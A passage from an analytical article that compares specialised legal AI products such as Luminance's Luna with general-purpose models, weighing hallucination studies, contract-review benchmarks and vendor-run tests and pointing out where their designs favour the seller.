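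Other AI companies also hold users responsible for outputs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that some have argued this in court, and quotes a lawyer who calls OpenAI's revised terms "just a shift in liability". Such disclaimers are therefore poor evidence that a product is inaccurate. But under them, a legal department that stops reviewing Luminance's work takes on the risk of whatever the software misses.

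## Whether specialised legal AI is more accurate than general models

A general-purpose model may serve a lawyer as well as a specialised legal model if both have the same documents to work from. General models improve quickly, and a lawyer can already give one a whole contract and ask it to quote the clause behind each answer. Their makers have also started selling them directly to legal departments. On its sales page *Claude for legal teams*, Anthropic offers connections to a customer's contract systems and a version of Claude inside Microsoft Word, and says it tests its models on contract review and citation accuracy. Goodman reports that Microsoft has also launched a legal agent for Word, and that OpenAI has hired a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad to lead its legal products.

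Researchers at LegalBenchmarks.ai came close to the same view after comparing 13 tools on contract drafting in 2025. They concluded that legal products stood out for fitting into lawyers' work, "not output performance", according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). Even Sills, who sells a legal model, writes that general models are "getting better and better". Like Harvey and Legora, the contract software Spellbook uses Claude, according to Anthropic's case study *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*.

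Alex Fortescue-Webb of Legora told Goodman that the requirements of legal work are hard to meet without "deep domain investment" and research based on authoritative sources. Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that uses Legora, called the general companies' legal tools "surface-level" by comparison, although he acknowledged that they make it harder to justify paying for a legal platform. He mostly cited practical advantages, which may be worth paying for but don't make the answers more accurate. A firm using Anthropic's plug-in has to adapt it to its own work and decide where its data will be stored, whereas Legora and Harvey handle both.

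Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns Westlaw, wrote in May that systems tuned for general benchmarks often struggle with real legal work, leaving gaps in completeness and in fidelity to sources. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark seems to give this claim only limited support. Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, reports that leading models fully completed fewer than 10% of the benchmark's 1,200 or so tasks. However, a model had to meet every criterion to complete a task, and the average task has about 60 of the benchmark's 75,000 criteria. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 9% of the tasks. A low score for general models also doesn't show that a legal product would do better.

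### Tests of legal research

The best-known test of legal AI products covers legal research rather than contracts. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to GPT-4 and three legal products: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions with an outside body before running the test, so they could not quietly drop any that gave awkward results.

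Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam papers, and 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

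The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claims. This is stricter than counting only invented cases. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real decision by someone else, so checking that the case existed would not have caught the error.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of them. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions. About half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. When the two Thomson Reuters tools, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's, answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

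The comparison also favoured the legal products. They could search a legal database, while GPT-4 could not and was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4. The gap therefore shows the value of looking things up, but little about whether training a model on legal text makes it more accurate.

In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) adapted a small open general model to Japanese law and measured the effects of search and training separately on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, which is worth 175 points. Letting the model search statutes and case summaries raised its score by 17 to 25 points. Training it on its own correct answers to past exams added 3 to 12. Shin's company offers the resulting model.

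But having the right documents did not prevent errors. Magesh and colleagues found a reasoning error in 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when the search results looked relevant. One answer included the claim that a court had recognised players' ownership of digital goods in the online game Second Life, but the passage the tool relied on only described an announcement by the game's owner. A model could misread a contract in the same way.

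The researchers chose hard questions, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Thomson Reuters responded that its internal testing found an error rate of 10%. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* (2026) that nobody can explain the difference without seeing how the company built its test. Two of them also worked on the original study. The products have changed since 2024, and the original study did not test Luminance.

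By late 2025 general models seemed to have caught up on accuracy. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, put 210 research questions to three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) gives ChatGPT's accuracy as 80%, against 79% to 81% for the legal products and 71% for the lawyers. One percentage point is about two questions, so the AI systems effectively tied. The legal products scored higher on source quality, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%, which Vals attributed to their access to legal databases.

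Even that small advantage may not represent the market. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large research company, vLex, withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then didn't want its results made public. If companies withhold poor scores, the published average for legal products will be too high.

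*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT, all general models, in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But the paper also mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

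### Tests on contracts

Contracts are a fairer test of Lightbody's argument for legal training. The first Vals report, from February 2025, included contract tasks such as extracting terms and redlining (marking proposed changes). According to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025), AI beat lawyers on four of the seven tasks. But Vals tested only legal products in that round, and Luminance was not one of them.

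The LegalBenchmarks.ai drafting test did include general tools, which were slightly more reliable overall than the legal ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reliable draft 73.3% of the time, compared with 57% for the average AI tool and 56.7% for the lawyers. But legal tools were much better at flagging risks, with explicit warnings in 83% of their outputs on high-risk tasks, compared with 55% for general tools and none for the lawyers. LawNext names six of the seven legal tools and describes the other only as a long-standing platform for large companies, so the unnamed tool could be Luminance.

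Onit, a legal software company, has published the most detailed comparison of how well specialised and general models read contracts. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested Onit's contract-trained model, Olava Extract, against five leading general models. Each model received the full text of 24 public contracts and had to fill in 26 fields, such as the governing law and the limits on liability, with supporting quotations. At least two lawyers had labelled each contract.

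Olava came first with an F1 score of 0.812, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general model with 0.796. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The two shares are more useful to a lawyer separately, so the table gives them as errors, pooled across all the fields.

| Model | Wrong, per 100 answers given | Missed, per 100 items the lawyers labelled |
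|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 19 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 10 |

The specialised model gave fewer unsupported answers, as Lightbody would expect, but GPT-5.4 missed fewer terms. A lawyer might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 for a first pass, because missed terms are harder to catch than wrong answers.

Gemini scored slightly higher than Olava on the clauses closest to Lightbody's examples, with 0.958 against 0.920 on assignment and 0.933 against 0.914 on limits of liability. The comparison covered only 24 contracts and included no significance tests, so none of these small gaps is reliable.

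Parts of the design also favoured Olava. Its developers had trained it on almost 90,000 labels in the required format, while the general models got instructions but no worked examples, and the scoring accepted only exact matches in some fields. A general model had generated those labels, so some of Olava's legal skill came from a general model. Onit also chose contracts in which a preliminary search had found at least 22 of the 26 terms, which left few chances to test whether a model correctly reports that a term is absent. Olava's clearest advantage was its cost of under 2 cents a contract in batches, against about 15 cents for the cheapest general model.

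Other companies report wider leads for their own products. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) describes a blind test on 19 real contracts, in which a lawyer scored 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's contract software 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. Ivo calls the study independent. However, its software was configured with the customer's contract review rules, while Claude received them in a prompt. Ivo says legal teams use the two products this way in practice. This setup is fair for someone choosing between products, but it prevents the test from isolating the effect of legal training. The scores also covered matters such as preserving a document's formatting.

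LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) has the same difficulty. LegalOn's product came first on all 21 contract requirements in the test, as judged by an AI model, with lawyers validating a sample of the verdicts. On the rating scale used in chess, it scored 87 points above the next system, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. LegalOn's product is built on the same general models it was tested against, but it checked one requirement at a time, while the general models had to check each contract against all the requirements in one pass. The result is good evidence for asking separate questions, which a patient user could also do with Claude. However, LegalOn also reports that general models were unreliable at confirming that a required statement was missing, a weakness that matters for Lightbody's argument.

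GC AI, another company that sells to legal departments, reports that its product scored 86.8% on the company's own test, while the best of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored 79.8%. Companies can be expected to publish tests they win, so these results would carry more weight if outsiders had run the tests.

Academic work is divided. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) found that no open general model in its tests matched the overall accuracy of Span NLI BERT, an older model fine-tuned on contracts, although several did as well or better on one of the narrower measures. The general models tested were fairly small ones that an organisation could run itself, not the leading commercial ones.

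Shin also tested contract review, using model contracts from the Japanese government. The legal model scored 0.240 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.475. Opus also did the grading, which may have helped it, and it is probably more than 100 times larger than the legal model. But the legal model also scored the same as the general model it came from. Luminance's training data is far larger than Shin's, so Luna may well have gained more from legal training, but the result suggests that such training doesn't always help with contracts.

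### Luminance's own test

Luminance does not appear by name in any of these comparisons. Its main published evidence is ContractIQ Bench, the in-house test it announced with Luna.

The test has 189,000 data points, annotated and reviewed by hand, that cover provisions such as liability caps, confidentiality and the right to end a contract without giving a reason. Sills writes that Luminance used documents and concepts absent from Luna's training data, which should prevent Luna from scoring well through memory alone. He also reports that legal experts consistently preferred Luna's outputs when they compared them without knowing which model had produced them. The main result was that Luna had "5% higher accuracy" than leading general-purpose models.

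These are sensible precautions, but Sills does not name the rival models, give their accuracy or explain whether 5% means percentage points. CFOtech, a trade news site, attributes the figure to the company and also refers only to leading general-purpose models. The table uses invented starting points to show how much the missing details matter.

| General model's accuracy | Luna, if 5% means percentage points | Luna, if 5% means a relative increase |
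|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65%, with 12.5% fewer errors | 63%, with 7.5% fewer errors |
| 80% | 85%, with 25% fewer errors | 84%, with 20% fewer errors |
| 90% | 95%, with 50% fewer errors | 94.5%, with 45% fewer errors |

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% would halve the errors, which a legal department would notice. A rise from 60% to 65% would remove only one error in eight, and lawyers would still have to check almost everything.

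The size of a specialised model's lead also depends on which general models it is compared with. In Onit's test, Olava led GPT-5.4 by 0.043 but Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.016. A 5% lead over the average general model could be much smaller against the best one, and it could disappear when a better model comes out. Onit's paper in May used Claude Opus 4.6, and by October Shin was using Opus 5.5.

Sills writes that Luna's advantage is clearest with unusual wording and absent terms. If so, this would be the best evidence yet for Lightbody's argument, since her example of a clause "written 100 different ways" is about unusual wording, and Onit's test hardly covered absent terms. But Sills gives no separate figures for either. An average gain of 5% could come from catching many more missing exceptions, or from reading ordinary confidentiality clauses slightly better.

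Guha and colleagues explain that a seller's own test needs this kind of detail because the company can define the task narrowly, choose examples that suit its system or report an average that hides weak areas. Their example is Paxton AI, a legal AI company that announced accuracy above 94% on a test so easy that very simple word-counting programs score almost perfectly. There is no sign that Luminance did anything similar, and it has a good reason to keep most of its test private, because developers could train their models on published questions. Luminance could still name the rival models, give the scores for each type of clause and release a small sample without spoiling the test.

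The published ContractIQ result covers only Luna. Luminance's customers also use the whole panel, which could be more accurate than both Luna and the general models Luna beat.
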